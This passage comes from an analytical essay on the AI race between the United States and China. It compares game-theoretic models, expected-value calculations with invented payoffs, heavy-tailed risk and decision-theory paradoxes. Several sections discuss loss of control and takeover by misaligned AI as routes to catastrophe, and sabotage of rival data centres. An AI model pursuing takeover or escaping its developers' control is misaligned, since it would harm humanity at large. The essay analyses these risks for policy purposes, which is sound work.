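where s is its own safety level and r is its rival's. The first half covers a safe win and a catastrophe of the country's own making. The second covers a safe victory by the rival and a catastrophe the rival causes.

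If two equally capable countries both pause, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, each has an even chance of a safe win and an expected value of 0.5. If one races instead, its chance of winning rises to 82% and its expected value becomes 0.6949 − 0.1226C. That is less than 0.5 when C is above about 1.6, so a country will pause if its rival does and it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good.

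C must be much higher to make a country pause while its rival races. If the country races too, its expected payoff is 0.425 − 0.15C. If it pauses, its expected payoff is 0.1824 − 0.1226C, which is better only when C is above about 8.9. Pausing alone reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to just over 12%, because the reckless rival will probably win and take the risk anyway. It also reduces the country's own chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 18%.

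The thresholds change a good deal with the assumptions. In the table, the countries are equally capable, and each row after the first changes one assumption.

| Assumptions | C needed to pause beside a pausing rival | C needed to pause while the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, racing 85% safe | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Racing 95% safe | 2.9 | 5.2 |

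Safer racing makes it more tempting to race alone, but it also makes it easier to pause while a rival races. In this model a country gains speed only by taking risks, so a rival that takes a 5% risk is not moving much faster than one that has paused.

The 85% is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. In one of these, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. But respondents to such surveys estimate how AI will turn out in general, while the model depends on how racing compares with pausing.

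### Four worlds

The thresholds separate four "strategic worlds", as Roussel and colleagues call them. With equal capabilities and the first row's assumptions, both countries race if C is below 1.6 ("Preemption"). Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust game ("Trust"). Above 8.9, each pauses regardless of what the other does ("Safe Harmony").

The remaining world, "Subversion", appears only when one country is well ahead. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both took the same precautions. It has so little to gain from racing that it pauses even against a racing rival once C exceeds about 1.4. The laggard, however, can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the frontrunner pauses, so it races unless C is above about 3.6. Between those values, the stronger country pauses while the weaker one races.

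In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a mutual pause requires a higher C to be stable when one country is ahead. C must be at least 1.6 when the countries are equal, 2.8 when the frontrunner has a 73% chance of winning, and 3.6 when it has an 88% chance. These results don't quite fit their statement that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when countries are neck and neck. The obstacle is the laggard, which will probably lose a careful contest and so gives up little by making it dangerous. If the model is right, export controls that lengthen America's lead could make China less willing to agree to a pause.

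### What the model leaves out

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations it only makes the winner harder to predict. The two countries' chances of winning always add up to 100%, and a very high σ brings each close to 50%. Even if both pause, one of them ends up with a safe superintelligence. The model doesn't include a stall or plateau, so any estimate of a sprint's expected value has to add an outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence.

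This also undermines the paper's conclusion that a pause becomes more attractive when neither side is sure that superintelligence can be built. The thresholds do fall when σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, but that is because luck matters more and cutting corners helps less, so the chance of winning by racing alone drops from 82% to 68%. This is different from doubt about whether superintelligence can be built, and we can't tell from the model whether such doubt would make a pause more or less attractive.

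C is measured on a scale where total defeat by the rival counts as 0 and a safe win, W, counts as 1. A C of 1.6 means the drop from defeat to catastrophe is 1.6 times as large as the drop from victory to defeat. A government that considers foreign domination as bad as extinction has a C of 0 and will always race. One that expects to survive defeat with its cities and most of its people might put C at 10 or more.

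Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. This evidence shows concern, but not that any government puts C above 1.6. Most of it also dates from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump has since opposed a slowdown. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely.

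### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion without putting a number on the risk. They argue that racing is self-defeating under two assumptions held by people who want the United States to race. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their survival.

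If both are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence, because it could disable their nuclear deterrent. They would have to act before it succeeded. If they could steal the research, they would keep pace, and the United States would have funded research that armed its rivals. If they couldn't steal it, they might attack the data centres. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. The rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide the project, but its demand for electricity and chips would probably give it away. Or the rivals might think they could win, which would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety.

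A project that avoided war would still have to keep its system under control. A system able to overpower the world's strongest armed forces would be the worst kind to lose control of, and the speed needed to get so far ahead would make losing control more likely, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue. If its developers did control it, a few people in one company or agency would have power over everyone else in the United States, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect from China.

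Katzke and Futerman argue that under these conditions, neither country would want to build superintelligence if it believed the other would not. That makes the race a trust game, and inspections could end it.

Katzke and Futerman also give a good argument against their own case for restraint. Suppose the United States is close to superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. Katzke and Futerman accept this. Their case for restraint therefore depends on an agreement that brings the 20% below 10%, because a non-negligible danger of losing control is not enough to justify stopping.

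Researchers disagree about whether an agreement could do that. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, the conditions under which arms inspections have worked. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are so alike and so closely connected that inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisable, for example with special hardware or watermarks. Current practice supports Vaynman and Volpe's view, because the companies closest to automating AI research use the same kinds of models and data centres for that work as they use to serve their customers.

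The two assumptions also have critics. In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI could not reliably destroy a nuclear power's weapons in a first strike, since nobody can rehearse such an attack and the defender can use decoys or move its forces at random. If he is right, countries have less reason to race or to attack a country that does. But Karl Mueller, also in the collection, points out that governments act on what they believe. A country could still strike because of a false rumour that a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent.

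The argument that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma also depends heavily on the assumption that states care above all about survival. A country that only wants to be safe gains nothing by racing against a rival that has stopped. But if it wants to dominate the century, or cure cancer ten years sooner, it might gain a lot, and the race could then be a prisoner's dilemma.

The two models even lead to opposite conclusions about racing. Katzke and Futerman treat domination by an adversary as no better than extinction. In the Roussel model, this assumption sets C at 0 when the winner takes everything, so both countries race. The models differ because a country that pauses in the Roussel model still has a 50% chance of losing everything to its rival, while in Katzke and Futerman's model, if both hold back, nobody builds superintelligence and both survive. Negotiators would have to decide which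 they were offering, because a frightened government would be much less willing to accept a temporary pause that leads to a careful race than a ban.

### Would China race anyway?

The value of a lead and the value of racing for one are easily confused. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a forum post, Mateusz, who wrote it at Convergence Analysis, a research group where Katzke also worked, separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to run together:

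1. AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
2. It would be good for the United States to have that advantage.
3. The United States could get it soon enough to justify the investment.
4. Racing is the best way to make American values prevail, even after rivals react.

Someone can accept the first three and reject the fourth, as the opening example shows. In that example, a lead was worth 100, and a sprint was worth 60 if China stayed passive but −70 if China sprinted in response.

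The usual reply is that China will race whatever the United States does, in which case the United States has nothing to gain by holding back. Suppose, in the example, that an American sprint is certain to provoke a Chinese one, and that if the United States holds back, China sprints anyway with probability q. Sprinting is then worth −70 and holding back is worth −120q. These are equal when q is 70/120, or about 58%. Washington should sprint if it thinks q is higher than that. If it thinks q is lower, it should hold back, even though the scores are those of a prisoner's dilemma.

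The textbook prisoner's dilemma gives a different answer because the players choose at the same time, so neither can influence the other. In the example, China watches what the United States does, so the better choice depends on how much an American sprint raises the chance of a Chinese one. If the American choice had no effect on that chance, sprinting would be better at every value of q.

The argument therefore depends on China's intentions, and there is little evidence about them. Writing in 2025, Mateusz found that the Chinese Communist Party was mostly interested in particular uses of AI and had not said whether it wanted world-dominating systems. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024. According to a journalist whom Mateusz cites, the commission gave no evidence that Beijing was seeking AGI for a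 decisive advantage. However, Roussel and colleagues report that Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan doesn't establish what the state wants, but the American race began with companies too. A government can also change its mind or hide a project, so Washington can't assume from Beijing's silence that it won't seek such systems.

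Mateusz adds a case that the race models leave out, in which AI levels off before anyone gains a decisive advantage. The race will then have produced two hostile powers with much better weapons and no winner, rather like the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a way to discourage a sprint without a treaty. If a country made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by hacking the data centres where it trains its models. The threat of sabotage would deter countries from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear attack.

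In the opening example, the threat would work by lowering the value of sprinting alone. Suppose sabotage stops the sprint and leaves the United States at −30, from wasted money and damaged equipment. If the chance of successful sabotage is k, a lone sprint is worth

60 × (1 − k) + (−30) × k = 60 − 90k.

The sprint's value falls below 0, the value of both countries holding back, when k exceeds two-thirds. If sabotage succeeded half the time, the sprint would still be worth 15.

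Two-thirds may be hard to reach. Mateusz points to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, which took years of preparation and detailed knowledge of the target. China has far more technical staff than Iran, and a country in a close race has strong reasons to protect its laboratories. Mueller suggests hardening AI facilities, hiding them and making them quicker to repair, among other measures. A saboteur could try to make the threat more believable by revealing how it would get in, but the target would then fix that weakness.

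Sabotage might also become routine instead of remaining a threat. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Repeating the game and allowing pre-emptive strikes make it less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

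Mueller's point about attribution makes routine sabotage more plausible. A country can deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, but only if it could tell who was responsible. An engineer who finds a corrupted training run may not know whether the cause was China, a disgruntled colleague or a bug. Hidden attacks are therefore tempting, and a government that suffers an ordinary accident may blame its rival and strike back.

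Timing is harder still, because sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds. Under nuclear deterrence, a country responds to an attack that everyone can see. A saboteur must judge from outside whether a burst of rapid progress is the start of a takeoff or will soon fade. METR struggled to judge this even with access to Anthropic's internal data. Striking at every burst risks a war over an ordinary plateau, but by the time a country is sure, the rival's AI may already be able to keep saboteurs out.

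## Calculating the expected value of a sprint

A government can calculate a policy's expected value by combining the odds of each path, the value of a lead on each and how it expects its rival to respond. The example below uses invented numbers to do this for an American sprint and for a policy of following and adopting. The units are arbitrary, so only the numbers' relative sizes matter.

### The payoff table

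| Outcome for the United States | Sprint | Follow and adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | −10 | +2 |
| Plateau | +5 | +15 |
| Takeoff: wins | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Takeoff: loses | −500 | −500 |
| Takeoff: catastrophe | −5,000 | −5,000 |

In a stall, the sprinter has paid for data centres it can't fill, while the follower gets a little use out of cheap existing tools. On a plateau both gain, but the follower gains more because it has spent its money putting AI into firms and hospitals. In a takeoff, the United States wins if it reaches superintelligence first and keeps control of it, and loses if China does. The choice of strategy changes how likely each of these takeoff outcomes is, but not how much it is worth.

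| Strategy in a takeoff | Win | Lose | Catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow and adopt | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −500 |
| Sprint, case A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −650 |
| Sprint, case B | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | −425 |

In case A, the expected value of the sprint is 0.50 × 1,000 + 0.30 × (−500) + 0.20 × (−5,000) = 500 − 150 − 1,000 = −650, which is 150 worse than following. In case B, the sprint is 75 better than following, although the only difference is that five percentage points of probability move from catastrophe to defeat.

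Now suppose takeoff has a 30% chance, a plateau 50% and a stall 20%. Following is worth 0.3 × (−500) + 0.5 × 15 + 0.2 × 2 = −142.1. The sprint is worth −194.5 in case A and −127.0 in case B. Nearly all of each total comes from takeoff.

Real outcomes wouldn't fall neatly into three categories. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building safeguards into AI chips, defends a similar simplification in its own model. It notes that any more complicated range of good and bad outcomes can be replaced with some single probability of a very good or very bad one without changing the conclusion. This is true as long as only the average matters.

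### What decides the result in a takeoff

Think of a takeoff as a defeat by default. A chance of winning adds the difference between winning and losing, and a chance of catastrophe takes away the difference between losing and catastrophe. Either strategy is therefore worth

lose + (chance of winning) × (win − lose) − (chance of catastrophe) × (lose − catastrophe).

Subtract the follower's value from the sprinter's, and the first term cancels. The sprint's advantage in a takeoff is

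(added chance of winning) × (win − lose) − (added chance of catastrophe) × (lose − catastrophe).

In the example, win − lose is 1,500 and lose − catastrophe is 4,500. Case A gives 0.20 × 1,500 − 0.10 × 4,500 = 300 − 450 = −150, and case B gives 300 − 0.05 × 4,500 = 75. Each percentage point added to the chance of winning raises the expected value by 15, and each point added to the chance of catastrophe lowers it by 45. A sprint therefore raises expected value only if it adds more than three points to the chance of winning for every point it adds to the chance of catastrophe.

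That ratio of three is the quantity Roussel and colleagues call C. The formula also reproduces their thresholds for pausing. For example, racing against a pausing rival raises a country's chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 12.3. Dividing the first by the second gives their threshold of 1.6.

The result also depends on what the government would do if it didn't sprint. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that its model scores conquest by a rival and destruction by AI as equally bad, though states would probably prefer conquest. It suggests that correcting this could make racing somewhat more tempting, especially when the risk of catastrophe is low. In the payoff table, however, the same correction makes the sprint less attractive. If defeat were scored at −5,000, the same as catastrophe, the sprint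 in case A would be worth −2,000 and following −3,200, so the sprint would be far better. With defeat at −500, following is better.

Both results are right because the alternative to racing is different in each. A follower loses more often than a sprinter, so a milder defeat helps the follower more. Two countries that keep an agreement not to build superintelligence never lose to each other, so a milder defeat helps only countries that race.

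*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a formula for the moment of deployment that shows the same thing. The first country to deploy AGI receives

(1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I,

where π (pi) is the chance that the system is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend. V is the economic benefit, S the share that goes to the follower, D the damage from a misaligned system and I the investment. Put in 1,000 for V, 5,000 for D, 10 for I and 0 for S. Deployment is then better than getting nothing if π is above 83.5%. But a leader that expects −500 if it waits should deploy at anything above 75%. Fear of the alternative has made it accept a one-in-four chance of disaster.

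### How likely takeoff has to be

When officials can't estimate a number precisely, they can work out how large it would have to be to change the decision. A draft white paper from HHS, the US health department, lists this method, called break-even analysis, among its tools for handling uncertainty. Here the number is the *break-even probability*, the chance of takeoff at which the two strategies have equal expected value.

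A sprint costs 12 more than following in a stall and 10 more on a plateau. If stall and plateau stay in the proportion 2 to 5, the average cost outside a takeoff is (2 × 12 + 5 × 10)/7, or about 10.6. The break-even probability is

(cost outside a takeoff) / (cost outside a takeoff + advantage in a takeoff).

For case B, the break-even probability of takeoff is 10.6/(10.6 + 75), or about 12%. Above that, the sprint has the higher expected value. Case A has no break-even point because the sprint is worse at every probability, by amounts ranging from 10.6 when takeoff is impossible to 150 when it is certain.

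The answer is extremely sensitive to how dangerous the sprint is. The table below varies that danger while keeping the sprint's chance of winning at 50% and the chance of catastrophe from following at 10%.

| Chance of catastrophe if the US sprints | Advantage of the sprint in a takeoff | Break-even probability of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +300 | 3% |
| 12% | +210 | 5% |
| 14% | +120 | 8% |
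| 15% (case B) | +75 | 12% |
| 16% | +30 | 26% |
| 17% | −15 | None |
| 20% (case A) | −150 | None |

The case for sprinting stops being plausible between 16% and 17%. A government that thinks cases A and B are equally likely should average them. The sprint is then 37.5 worse in a takeoff, so that government shouldn't sprint either.

Large stakes make takeoff matter even when it is improbable, but they don't determine which strategy it favours. If every takeoff value were ten times as large, the break-even probability in case B would fall to 1.4%, so even an unlikely takeoff would justify a sprint. In case A, the same change would make the sprint worse by 1,500 instead of 150. Anyone who argues for a sprint because superintelligence would change everything still has to show that sprinting improves the odds within a takeoff.

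Both strategies do badly in a takeoff here, so making a takeoff less likely would be worth a lot. At the 30% odds used above, choosing the sprint in case B gains 15.1. A follower that could reduce the chance of takeoff from 30% to 25%, perhaps through an agreement, would gain about 25.6.

The break-even formula assumes that sprinting doesn't change the chance of takeoff, which is doubtful, since the point of a sprint is to speed up AI. If the sprint in case B raised the chance of takeoff from 30% to about 33.5%, its advantage would disappear.

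### How much danger does a sprint add?

People who have studied the question disagree about whether a sprint adds danger at all. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that "every month of lead will matter for safety", because the risk is greatest in a tight race where nobody has time for caution. If a sprint produced a comfortable lead and the leader used it for testing, the chance of catastrophe might fall from 10% to 8%. The sprint would then be better by 390 in a takeoff, and its break-even probability would be under 3%.

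That requires a long enough lead and a government willing to use it up. Graylin puts the current lead over China at two or three months, and China could shrink it by sprinting in response.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing adds danger even if technical safety research goes well. They use a simple model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as developers stay within the range of capabilities they know how to handle. Research extends that range, and tests show when a new system is about to leave it. But a warning is useful only to a developer that can stop, and a race makes stopping harder. Racing also speeds up development, and if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems of a given strength before stronger ones replace them.

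Advocates of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems, both to study and to use as assistants, so slower progress would slow their work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical problems. Advanced systems help much less with reaching an agreement to prevent a war, or with passing laws that a parliament has to debate.

They also count five routes to catastrophe: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI, preventive war, a build-up of smaller disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the routes are independent and each has a 2% chance if the United States follows and a 4% chance if it sprints. The chance of at least one is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, for the follower and 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18.5%, for the sprinter. Solving alignment completely would remove one route and reduce the sprinter's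 total to 15.1%. That reduction is roughly the difference between case A and case B in the payoff table. The independence assumption is debatable, since well-behaved AI might help with the other four dangers or might be easier to misuse.

War could also break out without a takeoff. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that Taiwan supplies much of the world's advanced chips, and expect a race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war. The payoff table leaves this out. If a sprint raised the chance of war on a plateau by one percentage point, and war had a payoff of −1,000, the sprint's disadvantage on a plateau would double from 10 to 20. The break-even probability in case B would then rise from 12% to 19%.

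### When the average itself is unreliable

The −5,000 in the table is an average over many possible disasters, and the 1,000 an average over many possible victories. If the distributions of these outcomes have heavy tails, it may be impossible to estimate their averages reliably.

The standard model of a heavy tail is the *Pareto distribution*. In it, the chance that an outcome exceeds a size x is

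(m/x)^α,

where m is the smallest possible outcome and the exponent α (alpha) sets how quickly large outcomes become rare. Take m as 1. If α is also 1, the chance of exceeding 10 is 10%, of exceeding 100 is 1%, and of exceeding 1,000 is 0.1%. Outcomes ten times as large are ten times as rare, so those between 10 and 100 add as much to the mean as those between 1 and 10, and those between 100 and 1,000 add as much again. The total grows without end, and the mean is infinite. With an exponent below 1, each band adds more than the last.

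If the exponent α is above 1, each band adds less to the mean than the one before, and the mean is finite and equals m × α/(α − 1). The top fraction q of outcomes contributes a share q^((α − 1)/α) of the mean.

| Exponent | Mean, if the smallest outcome is 1 | Share of the mean from the top 1% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | Infinite | Undefined |
| 1.05 | 21 | 80% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 66% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 22% |
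| 3 | 1.5 | 5% |

Exponents close to 1 occur in practice. The economist Vilfredo Pareto observed that 20% of the population owned 80% of the land in Italy. That pattern corresponds to an exponent of about 1.16, which would give the top 1% about 53% of the land, according to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020).

The usual way to estimate an average is to collect data until the errors cancel out. With an exponent of 1.1, that takes a very long time. A sample of 100 outcomes has a 37% chance of containing none from the top 1%, in which case the sample mean is about 3.8 on average, although the true mean is 11. An analyst could not detect this underestimate from the sample alone, because the extreme outcomes would be missing.

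In *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, Taleb and Douady (2014) used simulations to measure a related error. The true share of the top 1% was 66%, but the average estimate was 41% from samples of 1,000 observations and still only 61% from samples of 100 million. The measured share can't exceed 100%, so the few samples that contain an enormous observation don't raise the average enough to offset the many that lack one.

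An analyst could estimate the exponent and calculate the mean from it, but small errors in the exponent can change the mean greatly. The mean is 11 at an exponent of 1.1 and 21 at 1.05. If the exponent is equally likely to be 1.1 or 1.9, the expected mean is about 6.6, more than double the mean of 3 at the midpoint, 1.5. If there is any chance that the exponent is 1 or less, the overall mean is infinite.

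Data can't rule out an infinite mean. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) reports that researchers who fitted Pareto distributions to deaths in major earthquakes and pandemics got infinite means, though no one can be certain that a real dataset comes from such a model. The actual mean must be finite, because the world's population limits the number of deaths, but it then depends heavily on that limit. With an exponent of 0.5, a minimum outcome of 1, and larger outcomes counted at the limit, a limit of 1,000 gives a mean of about 62 and a limit of a million gives about 2,000. For superintelligence, the limit depends on questions that no dataset will answer, such as whether to count people who haven't been born yet.

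Unlike earthquakes, AI takeoffs have no historical record, so a government can't estimate either tail, and the sprint's value depends on the difference between them. If both tails had exponents of 1 or less, the expected value would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Governments may prefer a decision rule that relies less on such averages, but anyone who uses expected value should avoid some common mistakes.

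### Ways to get the sum wrong

Counting only the favourable tail is the most damaging mistake. Suppose an analyst ignores catastrophe in case A and rescales the other chances to add up to 1. The sprint then appears to win 62.5% of the time and to be worth 437.5, while following is worth 0. A strategy that was 150 worse now looks 437.5 better, and a 2.4% chance of takeoff seems enough to justify it. Rendall and colleagues call analysis that leaves out loss of control "drastically incomplete". They also reject the common excuse that nobody can picture superintelligence clearly, since viruses killed people before modern medicine, when they were hard to conceive of.

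A subtler version of this mistake counts the catastrophe but inflates only the prize. If an analyst decides that superintelligence is twice as powerful as first thought and raises the value of winning to 2,000, the sprint in case A goes from 150 worse than following to 50 better. But a more powerful system would also do more harm in a rival's hands or out of control, and doubling all three values makes the sprint 300 worse than following. Katzke and Futerman's case against racing rests on the same link between the prize and the danger. Pessimists can make the opposite mistake by counting only catastrophe, which makes the sprint in case B look 250 worse than following when the full calculation puts it 75 better.

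The rival's response is easy to count twice. The chances in case A could already reflect a 60% chance that China responds with its own sprint and a 40% chance that it doesn't.

| China's reply to an American sprint | Win | Lose | Catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprints too (60%) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | −1,025 |
| Does not sprint (40%) | 0.65 | 0.225 | 0.125 | −87.5 |
| Weighted average (case A) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −650 |

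The sprint's expected value of −650 already includes the danger of provoking China. An analyst who subtracts a further penalty for starting an arms race would count that danger twice and get about −1,210. Leaving out China's reply is just as bad, because it raises the sprint's value to −87.5 and makes sprinting look more than 400 better than following. Likewise, if American restraint makes a Chinese sprint less likely, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect, the analyst should count that effect once, in the probabilities in the follower's row.

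Invented inputs also tend to be mistaken for measurements. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk of catastrophe from racing on surveys of AI researchers, but they also report median forecasts of around 5% for human extinction and an older survey that put bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. If we use each figure as the sprint's chance of catastrophe and leave the rest of the table unchanged, the sprint's advantage in a takeoff is +525 at 5%, +75 at 15% and −645 at 31%. A government could therefore cite a survey to support either sprinting or holding back, although none of the surveys compared the two.

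Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more careful with their own numbers, and warn readers not to put much weight on anything beyond their order. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They then lower the score for mutual racing to 1 because of their arguments about danger, and the score for racing alone to 3 because of their doubts about decisive advantage. With these scores, a country whose rival holds back does no better by racing than by holding back too.

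The warning is necessary. Taken literally, the final scores still favour racing if China might race and American policy can't change the odds. If American racing makes Chinese racing more likely, say from a starting chance of 40%, restraint comes out ahead only when racing would raise that chance above 60%. If mutual racing scores 0.5 instead of 1, the outcomes stay in the same order but the threshold drops to 48%. A ranking of outcomes can show which game two countries are in, but calculating an expected value also requires knowing how much better each outcome is than the next.

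GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) argues that people who base decisions on fully explicit formulas are often making a fundamental mistake. GiveWell, which recommends charities, prefers strong evidence to a high apparent expected value. One way to act on that preference is to treat an estimate as a noisy measurement and pull it towards what seemed likely beforehand. Suppose a government began by expecting sprinting and following to be about equal in a takeoff, give or take 100. It now estimates that sprinting is better by 75, give or take 200. Because the estimate is twice as uncertain as the starting view, it gets a fifth of the weight (100² divided by 100² + 200²), and the advantage shrinks to 15. The probability of takeoff at which sprinting breaks even then rises from 12% to 41%.

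The correction is easier to justify for charities, because earlier programmes show what results are normal. For a takeoff, the starting view is also a guess. If the government had started by expecting the sprint to be 50 worse, the same calculation would leave the sprint 25 worse, and it would not be justified however likely a takeoff was.

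## Choosing a decision rule when extreme outcomes dominate

If a government distrusts an expected value that depends mostly on rare, extreme outcomes, it can shrink its estimates, as GiveWell suggests, or use a different decision rule. Philosophers and economists have proposed many such rules, several in response to puzzles about gambling.

### The St Petersburg game

In 1713, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described a gamble with an infinite expected value. In the modern version, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The expected value is

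1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum grows without limit, like the mean of a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. Someone who maximised expected value would therefore pay any finite price to play once, despite a 75% chance of winning $4 or less.

Gabriel Cramér, another mathematician, replied in 1728 that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. If usefulness grows only with the square root of the prize, his version of the game, with prizes half as large, is worth about 2.9 coins. Ten years later, Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, proposed the logarithm instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that neither answer settled the matter because a casino can raise the prizes until their usefulness, or *utility*, doubles with each flip, which makes the sum infinite again. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded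 that a rational person's utility must have an upper limit.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the game is lying, because no bank has unlimited money. If the bank could pay at most 2³⁰ dollars, just over $1 billion, the game would be worth only $31. But a player who sees even a slight chance that the prizes are unlimited still faces Bernoulli's problem of a game with infinite expected value, because any positive fraction of infinity is infinite.

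### Pascal's mugging

The problem also arises with finite payoffs, as *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) shows in a short dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks the chance that the man has magic powers and will keep his word is one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days, which gives Pascal an expected return of 100 happy days in exchange for one. Pascal can find no mistake in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

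Pascal gives a better answer earlier in the dialogue, when the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents in cash. He replies that he finds this much less believable than an offer of ten times. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows, a mugger gains nothing by exaggerating. This assumption makes sense for cash, because few muggers have 20,000 livres, but it is harder to defend for magic. If the mugger can create 10¹⁶ happy days, it isn't obvious why being able to create 10¹⁸ should be a hundred times less likely.

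Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem in 2007, had used a version in which the mugger makes a threat instead of a promise, to kill an astronomical number of people, as described in the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*. By the same arithmetic, a person can end up paying to avoid a catastrophe that will almost certainly not happen.

### Reckless or timid

Refusing very long odds is harder than it sounds, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. In a version of their story, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years at 0.999², then 1,000 years at 0.999³. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, she has a ticket for 10^50,000 years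 that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

Any theory of such choices leads to one of three unpleasant results. On a *reckless* theory, every swap in the series is worth making, so people should give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough reward. On a *timid* theory, one of the swaps is not worth making, so at some point no increase in the reward, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

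A timid theory may have to rate the result of many changes no better than the original, even though each change seems to be an improvement. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer changes it so that it saves 10,000, except that in one out of every hundred cases where it would have worked, it saves only 999. Each later change multiplies the larger number by ten and saves one fewer person in those same exceptional cases. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody.

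If timidity comes from a ceiling on total value, the worth of an action can also depend on events it can't affect. If things went well in distant galaxies long ago, total value might already be so close to the ceiling that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost nothing.

Beckstead and Thomas don't recommend recklessness either, because a reckless person would prefer even the smallest chance of an infinite reward to any finite certainty. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, as the less bad option. His example is a donor with $2,000 who can either save one life for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. Most people would save the life, and Wilkinson shares that intuition. But he points out that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one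 experiment, many people judged an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk.

The philosopher Bradley Monton starts from the fact that people live only once, so nobody can average out a one-in-a-quadrillion bet the way an insurer averages risk over thousands of policies. Wilkinson accepts that this may be right for someone thinking only of their own life. But he replies that moral choices should be judged by how the world goes, and the world contains a vast number of people making such decisions.

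His reply works only if the gambles are mostly independent. Donors backing thousands of unrelated projects can expect a few to succeed, but governments that gamble on the same event will tend to win or lose together.

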